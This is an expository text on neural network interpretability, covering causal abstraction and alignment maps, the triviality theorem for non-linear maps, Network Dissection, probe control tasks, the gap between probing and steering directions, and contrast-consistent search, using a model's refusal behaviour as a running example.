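A Ramsey sentence for refusal contains phrases such as "typically causes", which don't specify what experiments would show that a state fills the role. The theory of causal abstraction makes this exact. An investigator writes the role as a small causal model, pairs its parts with parts of the network, and checks whether matching changes to the two have matching effects. However, the mathematics also shows that if the pairing can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network that does a task will pass the test for almost any account of how it does the task.

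### Causal models and alignment maps

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that fixes its value from the values of other variables. To run the model, one sets the inputs and works forward to the output. A neural network is already a causal model, in which the neurons are the variables and the weights determine the rules. One can write the role for general refusal as a much smaller model. Let *h* be 1 if the request is harmful, *c* be 1 if there is an instruction to decline, and *m* be 1 if necessary information is missing. Then

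r = 1 if h, c or m is 1, and r = 0 otherwise

and the reply is a refusal exactly when *r* is 1.

An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules alone. Setting *r* to 0 makes the small model comply with a harmful request even though *h* is still 1. Interventions can also be used to define causation. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner take this definition from the philosophy of science: *X* is a direct cause of *Y* if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y* while every other variable stays fixed.

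An alignment map specifies which neurons correspond to each variable of the small model, and how to translate their activations into its values. The groups of neurons can't overlap, and some neurons may have no counterpart. Call the network N and the small model S. Let τ translate states of N into states of S, and let ω translate interventions on N into interventions on S. The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if

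τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(S_ω(i))

for every intervention *i* that the map covers. On the left, one intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention first and runs the small model with it. The two routes must end in the same place. Making no change at all counts as an intervention, so the network and the small model must also agree in normal use.

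### A network that compares pairs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the condition with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is 1 if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. The obvious small model has two inner variables, B₁ and B₂. B₁ is 1 if the objects in the first pair are the same, and B₂ is 1 if those in the second pair are. The answer, C, is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

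They also built a small network by hand for this task. ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged. The first hidden layer is

u₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), u₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), u₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

so u₁ + u₂ is the size of the difference within the first pair, and u₃ + u₄ is the size of the difference within the second. The next layer compares the two differences and also copies them forward:

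v₁ = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − u₃ − u₄), v₂ = ReLU(u₃ + u₄ − u₁ − u₂), v₃ = u₁ + u₂, v₄ = u₃ + u₄

The output is

y = ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 0.99v₃ − 0.99v₄)

and the answer is 1 if *y* is 0, and 0 if *y* is positive. The last two weights have to be negative. If they were +0.99, two pairs that both differ would give an output of 1.98 and the wrong answer.

The alignment map pairs B₁ with u₁ and u₂, and translates them as "same" when they are equal. It pairs B₂ with u₃ and u₄ in the same way, and C with *y*. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the small model.

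Suppose the network receives the input (1, 1, 0, 1). The first two values match and the last two differ, so the answer should be 0. We then repeat the run, but replace u₁ and u₂ with 1 and 0, the values they take on an input that begins (1, 0).

| | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | 0 |
| After the swap | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

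The small model gives the same results. Normally B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, so C is 0. The swap corresponds to setting B₁ to 0, which makes B₁ and B₂ equal, so C becomes 1. The input still begins with a matching pair, but the rest of the network now treats that pair as mismatched.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on a source input, records some of its activations, and inserts them into a run on a base input. The inserted values are always ones that the network produces by itself. Other values can make the abstraction fail, even in the small network. No input makes u₁ and u₂ both equal to 1, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. If an experimenter forces them both to 1 when the second pair matches, the alignment map translates the state as "same", so the small model answers 1, but the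 network outputs 0.02, which counts as 0. It would be odd to count this failure against the abstraction, since the state never occurs, so *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) leaves the translation undefined for inner states that no input produces.

Interchange interventions can distinguish *h* from *r*. Suppose the base prompt is a request for a soup recipe, and the source prompt is another harmless request with an instruction to decline. Then *h* is 0 for both prompts, but *r* is 0 for the base and 1 for the source. Inserting the source's value of *h* into the base run should change nothing, while inserting its value of *r* should make the model refuse to give the recipe. If swapping the value along a proposed harm direction makes the model refuse, that direction does not implement *h*.

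Real networks rarely fit a small model perfectly. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested swaps after which the two give the same output:

IIA = (swaps with matching outputs) / (swaps tested)

If the base and the source are always the same input, this score is ordinary accuracy. For a task with two equally common answers, guessing would score about 50%. The number of possible swaps grows quickly with the number of inputs. A version of the pairs task with three shapes has 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Exchanging both inner variables takes a base and two sources, so there are 81³ = 531,441 combinations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked by computer that a hand-built network passes them all. For a language model, investigators can test only a sample, so the score depends on how they choose the sample.

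A model with an imperfect score can be preferable to one with a perfect score. Suppose a dog classifier's inner state responds to wolves as well as dogs, and the network labels both "dog". A small model with a variable for "dog" will not match the network's output on swaps that involve wolves. A model with a variable for "dog or wolf" will fit perfectly, but on that model the state is never wrong. Geiger and colleagues conclude that, in general, an inner state can misrepresent something only if one is sometimes entitled to prefer a less accurate abstraction, for instance because it is simpler or because the wider system treats its failures as errors to correct. The score doesn't determine which of the two models to prefer, so Fodor's "dog or wolf" problem remains.

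### Distributed alignment search

In the hand-built network each variable has its own neurons. Trained networks are usually less tidy, because one neuron may contribute to several variables. A small network in *Causal Abstraction* shows how this defeats a simple swap. The network computes whether x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and its two hidden neurons hold the inputs in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees:

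y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂, y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output rule undoes the tilt, adds the two recovered inputs, and answers 1 if the total is 2. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), transferring the source's value of x₁ should produce the answer 1, because both inputs would then be 1. But swapping the first neuron gives hidden values of (0.94, 0.94) and a total of about 1.77, so the answer stays 0. Rotating both sets of hidden values back by 20 degrees, swapping the first coordinate and rotating the result forward again gives (1.28, 0.60). The total is then 2 and the answer is 1.

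Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance. Distributed alignment search finds one by training, in the following steps:

1. Choose a layer, and choose how many rotated coordinates, *k*, to assign to a variable of the small model.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both activations by multiplying them by a matrix **W**.
3. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
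4. Compare the output with the small model's answer for the same swap, and adjust **W** to make that answer more probable.

The matrix is orthogonal, so it preserves lengths and angles. The network's own weights never change. After many rounds, the experimenter measures interchange intervention accuracy on swaps not used in training.

When *k* is 1, this amounts to exchanging the reading along a single direction **d**:

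**a**_new = **a** + (**d**·**a**′ − **d**·**a**) **d**

where **a** is the base activation and **a**′ the source activation. Take the dog direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (5, 0), which has a dog reading of 3. If a picture of a lawn gives (3, −1), its dog reading is 1, and the swap produces (3.8, −1.6). This has a dog reading of 1, while the reading along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is still 4. Ablation would have set the dog reading to 0, whether or not any picture produces that value.

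The method has had some success on the pairs task. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers trained a network on the task by ordinary means and could not match its neurons directly to B₁ and B₂, but that a rotation was enough to reveal both variables. The network had apparently learned something close to the symbolic solution, although some had thought that only a symbolic system could learn to generalise on such tasks.

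### Rocks, walls and finite automata

Philosophers worried about overly permissive mappings long before anyone applied them to neural networks. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that on a naive view of implementation, nearly everything implements nearly every computation. For example, a machine might pass through the states A, B, A. A rock warming in the sun also passes through a series of physical states. If we label the first and third of these "A" and the second "B", then on the naive view the rock implements the same computation as the machine.

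An obvious fault in this argument is that it covers only what actually happened. A working machine would have done something else if it had started in state B, but the labels on the rock don't specify what would have happened in that case. David Chalmers replied to Putnam and Searle by requiring the causal relations to match as well. He also replaced the machine's single overall state with one made of several parts, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. A rock labelled after the fact has no such parts that affect one another in the right way.

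Causal abstraction appears to meet Chalmers's conditions, because it requires agreement under interventions and gives each variable its own neurons or coordinates. But Chalmers's reply to the triviality problem doesn't limit how complicated the translation between the system and the computation can be, although for some time meeting his conditions seemed enough to avoid the problem.

### The theorem of Sutter and colleagues

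Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this omission is fatal. They allow any reversible function, however contorted, in place of the rotation in distributed alignment search. Their theorem then states that every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that does the task, as long as five assumptions hold:

- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as one can with all texts or all digital images of a given size.
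- Two different inputs never produce identical activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

None of these conditions is very restrictive. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1, ignoring rounding on real computers. The third can fail in language models with a large vocabulary, but apparently rarely does. The theorem covers only interventions that insert values the network produces on actual inputs, possibly after earlier swaps. This restriction is standard in practice, and it also kept the hand-built network out of the impossible state in which u₁ and u₂ are both 1.

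The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Since one could list the inputs, one could also list the activations that ever occur at a layer, including those that follow earlier swaps. The space of possible activations is vastly larger than any list, which leaves room to recode each listed activation so that any one of its new coordinates is enough to work out the whole activation. The coordinate assigned to a variable then contains that variable's value, along with everything else about the input. The spare coordinate keeps a copy for later use.

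When an experimenter swaps one coordinate, the serial numbers usually no longer match. Such a combination never arises in a normal run, so the map can decode it into any unused activation. The serial numbers identify the base, the source and the swapped variable, which together determine the algorithm's answer. By the third assumption, some activation makes the rest of the network give that answer. Small changes to that activation don't alter the answer, so infinitely many nearby activations also produce it, and the map uses one that is still free. Repeating this for every possible swap makes the network match the algorithm perfectly.

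The map is in effect a huge lookup table. For example, an absurd algorithm for detecting dogs might first compute *q*, which is 1 if either the picture shows a dog or its top left pixel is dark, but not both. It then answers "dog" if either *q* is 1 or the pixel is dark, but not both. The pixel cancels out, so the algorithm labels every picture correctly. If an accurate dog classifier meets the assumptions, some map makes *q* one of its inner variables, even if the classifier contains nothing that an engineer would recognise as *q*. Swapping *q* between pictures will then have exactly the effects that the algorithm predicts.

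Likewise, any network that declined the right requests and met the other conditions would implement the small model with *h* and *r*, even if its refusals came from hundreds of slight tendencies, as on Dennett's tacit view. It would also implement any rival model that gave the same replies without a variable for harm. If a state can be anything that some reversible function picks out, a Ramsey sentence, which begins "there is a state", adds almost nothing to a description of the network's behaviour.

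### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity and measured how well each performed. The simplest selected individual neurons, the next was the usual rotation, and the most complex was a reversible neural network whose size they could vary.

The network for the pairs task had three layers of 16 neurons and reached over 99% accuracy. With rotations, swap accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the two comparisons are available early on and that the network then merges them into an answer. With the reversible network, swap accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the results no longer indicated where the comparisons happen.

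The most complex map reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy even on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The theorem doesn't predict this, because it assumes a network that does the task. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, so the map can't improve the network's ordinary answers. After a swap, they no longer cancel, and the inverse can turn the mixed coordinates into an activation that happens to produce the required output. Interchange intervention accuracy then measures what the map has learned.

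They found something similar in Pythia, a family of small language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second. Only the two larger of the four model sizes tested learned the task. The complex maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes, and did so perfectly when the weights were random. The largest model began to master the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map worked almost perfectly on it from the start of training. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own, and came close to perfect only once training was complete.

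For an algorithm that copies the first object in the pairs task into an inner variable and does all the comparing afterwards, accuracy stayed near 50% with every map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists if the network meets the assumptions. The reversible network was probably too small. When trained on 1,000 swaps, it got over 99% of them right, but when trained on 1.28 million, it got no more than 55% of them right. The activations did seem to contain the necessary information, since no two of 1.28 million inputs gave identical activations. But inputs with the same results on both comparisons could have extremely similar activations, which would make them hard to separate. A failed search is therefore weak evidence about whether a network has a variable, as is a successful search with a powerful map.

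### Restricting the map to rotations

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps such as rotations. That restriction blocks the construction in the proof, because a rotation can't assign serial numbers to activations or decode each mismatch separately. A rotation of 16 coordinates has 120 adjustable angles, far too few to memorise a million swaps. Rotations also seem to detect something real, since in the Pythia results they did well only once the model had learned the task.

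The protection is weaker in large models because a rotation of 1,000 coordinates has about half a million adjustable angles, which leaves much more room for memorising. Sutter and colleagues note that linear methods have sometimes scored above chance on random networks, and that in their own experiments a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task. Researchers still need to compare a high score from a rotation with the score for an untrained network of the same design.

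The restriction may also exclude genuine variables. Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its place in the list as an order of magnitude. In a simplified version, let the symbol *a* be (1, 0) and *b* be (0, 1), and shrink each successive item by a factor of ten. The list *a, b, a* becomes

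(1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

while *a, b, b* becomes (1, 0.11). To find the third symbol, one has to work out the first and subtract it, then do the same with the second, like peeling an onion. No rotation gives the third symbol a coordinate of its own, because the first and third *a* lie along the same line. An investigator who allowed only linear maps would miss a variable on which the network plainly relies.

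It is less clear whether large language models store anything this way. Geiger and colleagues reported that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues describe the evidence for non-linear codes as strong, and cite language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Much of this disagreement is about what "linear" means. Geiger and colleagues count the circle as a linear feature with more than one dimension, because it lies in a flat plane that a rotation can isolate, which lets researchers swap the plane's two coordinates together. Sutter and colleagues count it as non-linear because no single line orders the days. An onion code is harder to count as linear, since its variables share the same coordinates.

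Sutter and colleagues also cite evidence that curved probes recover sentence structure from language models better than linear ones do. But this evidence concerns what can be decoded, and a causal variable must also pass intervention tests. A representation can also appear non-linear because researchers chose the wrong concept to look for. Researchers first reported that a model trained on the board game Othello represented the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) then found a linear representation by labelling each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent instead of as black or white. Whether large language models have non-linear causal variables therefore remains open. Linearity is a reasonable working assumption for these models, but it is not part of what it means to implement an algorithm.

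### Requiring states that the network itself uses

Another remedy is to require that the states be native to the network, meaning that its own later stages use them. Geiger and colleagues give an example of a foreign state. In a circuit for the pairs task, one inner variable, D₁, compares the first pair, and the other, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The circuit never compares the second pair separately. Yet defining B₂ as 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal always gives the right value for the second pair, and under that translation the circuit implements the ordinary small model.

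To set B₁ to 1 in this circuit, the experimenter has to set D₁ to 1 and rewire D₂ so that it compares only the third and fourth inputs. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that the circuit implements the model in a minimal sense, since these operations give perfect control over it, but they add that such a claim may explain very little. The second point seems more important, because the rewiring supplies exactly the comparison that the circuit was supposed to contain, much as the answer key in the theorem supplies the algorithm's answers. If an experimenter's map itself has to compute whether a request is harmful, then finding *h* with it shows that the map can detect harm but provides little evidence about the chat model.

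A "natural" state is difficult to define mathematically. The definition would need a criterion other than control over the output, because the contrived maps provide that too. The best available guide is probably how the next part of the network processes its input. A layer usually begins by taking weighted sums, so it can easily use a variable that lies along a direction. This favours linear maps in many networks but does not require them. A recurrent network repeats the same step, so it could decode an onion code one symbol at a time, and the code would be natural for that network.

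### Prediction on new inputs

The remaining reply is to judge a map by what it predicts. Geiger and colleagues point out that people usually want to know what a system will do on new inputs or after more training, as well as to explain the behaviour they have already observed. Suppose a child succeeds at the pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down. If the child fails with the arrows, the inner state represents at most sameness among shapes and faces.

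Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind. Their main experiments on Pythia used new test sentences, but the names in them had also appeared in the map's training data. When they tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find an alignment for the random version of the largest model. For the trained version, the complex map still worked perfectly and a rotation did reasonably well. This is the clearest experimental separation between a network that has learned the task and one that hasn't, and it doesn't depend on ruling out non-linear maps. However, it comes from one model and one task. The earlier success with new sentences also shows that a test can be too easy if its inputs share features with the training data that a memorising map can exploit, such as names.

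Geiger and colleagues describe work by Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables in a language model and then used those variables to predict whether the model would answer variants of a task correctly. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers might be asked the same question in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Broadly, the models succeeded when they had matched the new question to an algorithm they already used. The variables helped predict behaviour in cases where other methods could fail.

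The theorem still holds when maps are tested on new inputs, because its perfect map covers every possible input. An infinitely long list of answers would pass any such test. In practice, though, these tests rule out maps that were fitted to a limited sample and capture nothing systematic. If a map learned from some inputs correctly predicts the effects of swaps on quite different ones, the network probably has a regularity that both sets share. The mere existence of a map gives no such evidence about the network.

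Geiger and colleagues conclude that causal role alone isn't enough to identify a representation when one wants to predict unobserved behaviour. A functionalist can accept this by keeping the role as it is and restricting what the Ramsey sentence allows to count as a state. For refusal, an investigator might fit a map for *h* on English requests about weapons, then test swaps on requests about poisons and fraud in several languages, with an untrained model as a control. Passing this test would make a contrived match unlikely, but it would not show that the small model is the only one that fits, since several algorithms can sometimes fit even one small network.

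## Evidence from activations alone

Interchange interventions require an experimenter to change a network's activations. Many claims about features rest on a simpler method, in which researchers run inputs through a network, record the activations and look for a match with a concept. With labelled pictures, they can check whether dogs typically activate a unit and whether other things leave it inactive, which tests half of the dog detector's role. Recordings test much less of the refusal role, which consists mostly of the feature's effects.

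### Network Dissection

In the 2010s most image classifiers were convolutional networks. Each unit in such a network applies one small filter at every position in the picture, so its output is a coarse map of where it responds. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used these maps to label units automatically. They assembled a collection of pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to animals and whole scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that belong to the concept. The method works as follows:

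1. Find the level that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the pictures.
2. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the picture and mark the region above that level.
3. Compare this region with the labelled region for each concept.

The score for a unit and a concept is their intersection over union, with the pixels added up over the pictures:

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them)

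If a unit's active regions cover 200 pixels, dogs cover 300, and 100 pixels are in both, the score is 100/400 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if it scored above 0.04, and named it after the concept with the highest score. Two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area. This is stricter than it sounds, because each unit counts as active at only 0.5% of positions. If a concept fills 5% of the area, even a unit that is active only on that concept can't score more than 0.5/5 = 0.1.

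Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied a later version of the method to VGG-16, a network that classifies scenes. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 93 of the 1,825 concepts they tried: 51 objects, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Freiesleben objects that even in ResNet, which had the most matches in the original study, only a small fraction of units pass the threshold and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. People see meaning in more units than pass the threshold. In AlexNet, an older network, raters agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. They accepted the automatic label for 71% of these units, and descriptions written by people for 91%.

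The units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer match more distinct concepts than random directions do. Bau and colleagues showed this in 2017 by rotating the layer's coordinates at random, which reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%. But a rotation need not change what a network computes, so a layer can support the same classifications whether or not its units match concepts people have words for.

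The results for animals show how loosely a unit can match its label. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, found a unit in the network GoogLeNet that responded to both horses and dogs. The method keeps only the best label for each unit, so the tally would list this one as a detector of only horses or only dogs. They also took an AlexNet trained to classify objects and retrained it to classify scenes. Two of its dog units became detectors of horses and cows, which are common in scenes such as pastures. A unit for white dogs became a waterfall unit, with "white" and "crystalline" as its best labels at stages in between.

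Of the 256 units, 139 kept their label. Of the 117 that changed, 47 moved to something similar in shape, 31 to something similar in texture and 18 to something similar in colour, but only 13 to a similar kind of object. The white-dog unit may have been responding mostly to pale, textured patches all along, which often belonged to dogs in the first set of pictures. But retraining changes the weights, so the unit may have been a reasonable dog detector beforehand. Tracing what feeds into a unit, as researchers later did for a dog-head circuit, is a better guide to what it detects.

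In 2020 Bau and colleagues also switched off some of these units to test whether a network relies on them. They removed the 20 units with the largest effect on recognising ski resorts, and accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where chance is 50%. The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The result shows that the network needs the 20 units to recognise ski resorts, but because they were chosen for their effect on that task, it doesn't show whether the snow unit matters because it detects snow.

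### Why the strongest examples mislead

The quickest way to name a unit is to look at the pictures that activate it most. The raters in the 2017 study saw the top 15. These show what pictures contain when the unit is most active, but whether the unit detects dogs depends on how it responds to pictures with and without dogs. Zhou and colleagues report that, in the rotated AlexNet, the pictures that most activated one direction showed heads very consistently, yet over the whole collection the direction matched heads less well than a single unit did.

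An airplane unit in VGG-16 shows how large the gap can be. Bau and colleagues found that, with a suitable cut-off, it told ImageNet's two airplane categories from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the share of airplane pictures above the cut-off and the share of other pictures below it. If both shares were 85.6% and each category had 100 pictures, 171 of the 200 airplane pictures would pass the cut-off, but so would about 14,370 of the 99,800 others. Only about 1% of the pictures that passed would show an airplane, even if all 15 of the pictures that activated the unit most did.

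The unit can still be a good detector, because later layers receive its activation value rather than a yes-or-no result at one cut-off, and can give moderate values little weight. But to find out what the unit does, a researcher has to sample from its whole range, including the middle, where most of its activity may be. The researcher also has to collect examples of airplanes and look for ones that don't activate the unit.

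Recordings of activations can show that a feature isn't necessary for an output only if the output occurs while the feature is inactive. Bau and colleagues studied a network that generates pictures of kitchens, and found a unit whose activation predicted large windows with 78.2% accuracy. The network sometimes drew windows while this unit was inactive, so the unit can't be necessary for them. A generator's units act before the picture exists, so this unit is more like a refusal state than a dog detector. Similarly, if a model refuses even once while its activation along a proposed refusal direction is low, that is evidence that it can refuse without that direction. The prompts with the highest activations are much less informative. If they are all blatant requests for help with weapons, the direction could be the refusal state *r*, the harm state *h* or a detector of alarming words.

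### Probes and control tasks

*Network Dissection* looked for concepts in single units, but similar tests work for other features. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts any single number computed from the input as a unit, including the reading along a direction or an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Directions that come from probes also carry a risk of overfitting, because the researcher fits them to the labels. A layer with 4,000 neurons has so many dimensions that a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of 1,000 pictures, even one produced by tossing a coin. Testing on new pictures helps, but a probe that has memorised the old pictures can still do well if the new ones resemble them, for instance because they show the same animals.

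In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. As *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) describes the method, the researcher trains a second probe on randomised labels and reports the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Suppose a probe for dogs correctly classifies 95% of new pictures. For the control task, the researcher tosses a coin for each animal and gives every photograph of that animal the resulting label. No concept connects these labels, so a probe can do well only by remembering which animal got which label. If it scores 90% on new photographs of the same animals, selectivity is 95 minus 90, or 5 points, and the original 95% means little. A control score of 52% would give a selectivity of 43 points.

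*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports probes that clearly pass a shuffled-label control. The networks solved small formal tasks, such as tracking nested brackets or whether a count is odd or even. Probes for the relevant quantity were 100% accurate on the bracket task and at least 99.97% accurate on the odd-even task. With shuffled labels, they were about 24% and 50% accurate, the same as guessing from the position in the sequence.

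Selectivity can't show that the probe has found the right concept. If all the dogs in a collection of images are standing on grass, a probe trained to find dogs may detect grass instead, and it will still do far better on the real labels than on random ones. Selectivity also can't show that the network uses the information the probe reads.

### Probes that detect but do not steer

Changing a model's activations along a probe's direction often doesn't change the model's behaviour, which suggests that the probe hasn't found the state that fills the concept's role. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes detected when a model was hallucinating (stating something false as fact), but steering along their directions corrected 0% of the errors. This held across models of different designs and sizes. The paper concludes that such directions correlate with the process that commits the model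 to an answer but are not the mechanism behind it.

That may be true, but there is also a geometric reason for such failures, which applies even if the network does use the concept. Imagine again a layer with two neurons. On average, pictures with dogs differ from other pictures by (2, 1). Within each group, the first neuron varies a lot, with a variance of 4, and the second varies independently with a variance of only 0.25. The best linear probe gives less weight to the noisy neuron by dividing each difference by the variance:

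**w** = (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4)

Readings along **w** separate the averages of the two groups by 2.2 standard deviations, while readings along (2, 1) separate them by only 1.2. But (2, 1) is better for steering, because adding it moves the average activation for pictures without a dog exactly to the average for pictures with one. Adding a multiple of **w** mostly changes the second neuron and moves the activation to a region where few pictures of either kind lie.

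Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions running from a probe of this kind to the difference between the averages, and compared them at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked better with directions nearer the difference between averages in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, also distinguish between a direction that separates two classes and one that moves an activation from one class to the other. The two directions are the same if nothing else in the layer is correlated with the concept, which is rarely a safe assumption.

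The directions that probes find can be nearly unrelated to those used for steering. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compared probes for the values that a text emphasises, such as accuracy, with steering directions. The cosines between them, which would be 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, were all between 0.01 and 0.09, about what random directions would give.

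In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a probe separated fake from real cases perfectly, but the direction that made the model refuse was a mediocre detector. Its AUC was about 0.7, meaning that it ranked a random fake case above a random real one about 70% of the time. We would expect this under the causal model of general refusal, because missing information is only one cause of *r*. A direction for *r* should therefore be an imperfect guide to whether information is missing, and a good detector would be further upstream. For reply format, by contrast, a single direction both steered and detected almost perfectly.

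Failed steering is weak evidence that a model doesn't use the information a probe detects, because the probe's direction may be the wrong one to add. Steering may also be unable to produce the intended effect. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on factual questions. On questions where the models had given varying wrong answers, the models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often, but steering rarely produced a correct answer, even where the model could give one.

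### Contrast-consistent search

All of these probes need labels, and for some questions nobody knows the correct label. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find the concept of truth without any labels, by specifying only that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. They expected few other features in a language model to behave like this.

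Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from yes–no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" It turns each one into a pair of texts: x⁺, where the answer is "Yes", and x⁻, where the answer is "No". The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then turns each activation into a number *p* between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

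(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The consistency term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the confidence term is 0 when at least one of them is 0.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the second term, a probe that always gave 0.5 would have zero loss. To answer a question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). In the first row this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means true, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result.

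On ten sets of questions, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and probes trained on labels gave 83.7%. In another test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. This lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while contrast-consistent search on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The models are far weaker than current ones, but at the time this was striking evidence that answers read from a model's activations could be more accurate than the answers it gave.

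### Searching for concepts by their relations

In 2023 Kaarel Hänni, writing for a team of six, pointed out that Burns and colleagues had in effect carried out Ramsification, the procedure that produces a Ramsey sentence. Their theory is that some unknown quantity has opposite values for a statement and its negation, and that one of the two values is close to the maximum. They searched the network for whatever came closest to fitting this theory. Hänni expected that some convoluted quantity would always fit a theory very well, and hoped to exclude such quantities by considering only features that a network has learned because they are useful.

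The same method could work for other concepts. For probability, one can add the constraint that the feature's value for "A" should equal the sum of its values for "A and B" and "A and not B". For preference, one could show a model pairs of lotteries and look for a feature that satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice, such as that if it ranks the first lottery above the second and the second above the third, it should rank the first above the third. For utility, the feature's value for an even chance of two outcomes should be the average of its values for those outcomes.

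Hänni also argued that if a probe needs thousands of labelled examples, it may be picking out something quite artificial. If a few relations are enough to find a concept, a short description distinguishes it from everything else in the network, which suggests that it is natural for that network.

Hänni's team had not run these experiments, and their post describes a serious problem with preference and utility. The expected value of any quantity obeys the same rules as expected utility. If the lotteries are over holidays, expected rainfall satisfies the rules just as well as expected enjoyment does. An experimenter would have to find a way to make the model's preferences more prominent than its estimates of the weather.

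The relations also specify much less than a causal role, because they describe only a pattern among readings. A state that tracked truth perfectly but had no effect on the model's answers would satisfy them. Hänni raises this in a footnote and suggests that such a state might still be worth finding for someone who only wants to read the model's internal states, not edit them.

### Arbitrary features satisfy the relations

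Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the relations don't pick out truth at all. Take any yes–no property of questions, such as whether the question mentions an animal. Let *g* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and define a probe by

p(x⁺) = g and p(x⁻) = 1 − g

The consistency term is (g − (1 − (1 − g)))² = 0. The confidence term is also 0, because either *g* or 1 − *g* is 0. The probe therefore has a perfect loss, and its answer to every question is *g*. It outputs "Yes" for "Are cats reptiles?" and "No" for "Is Paris in France?"

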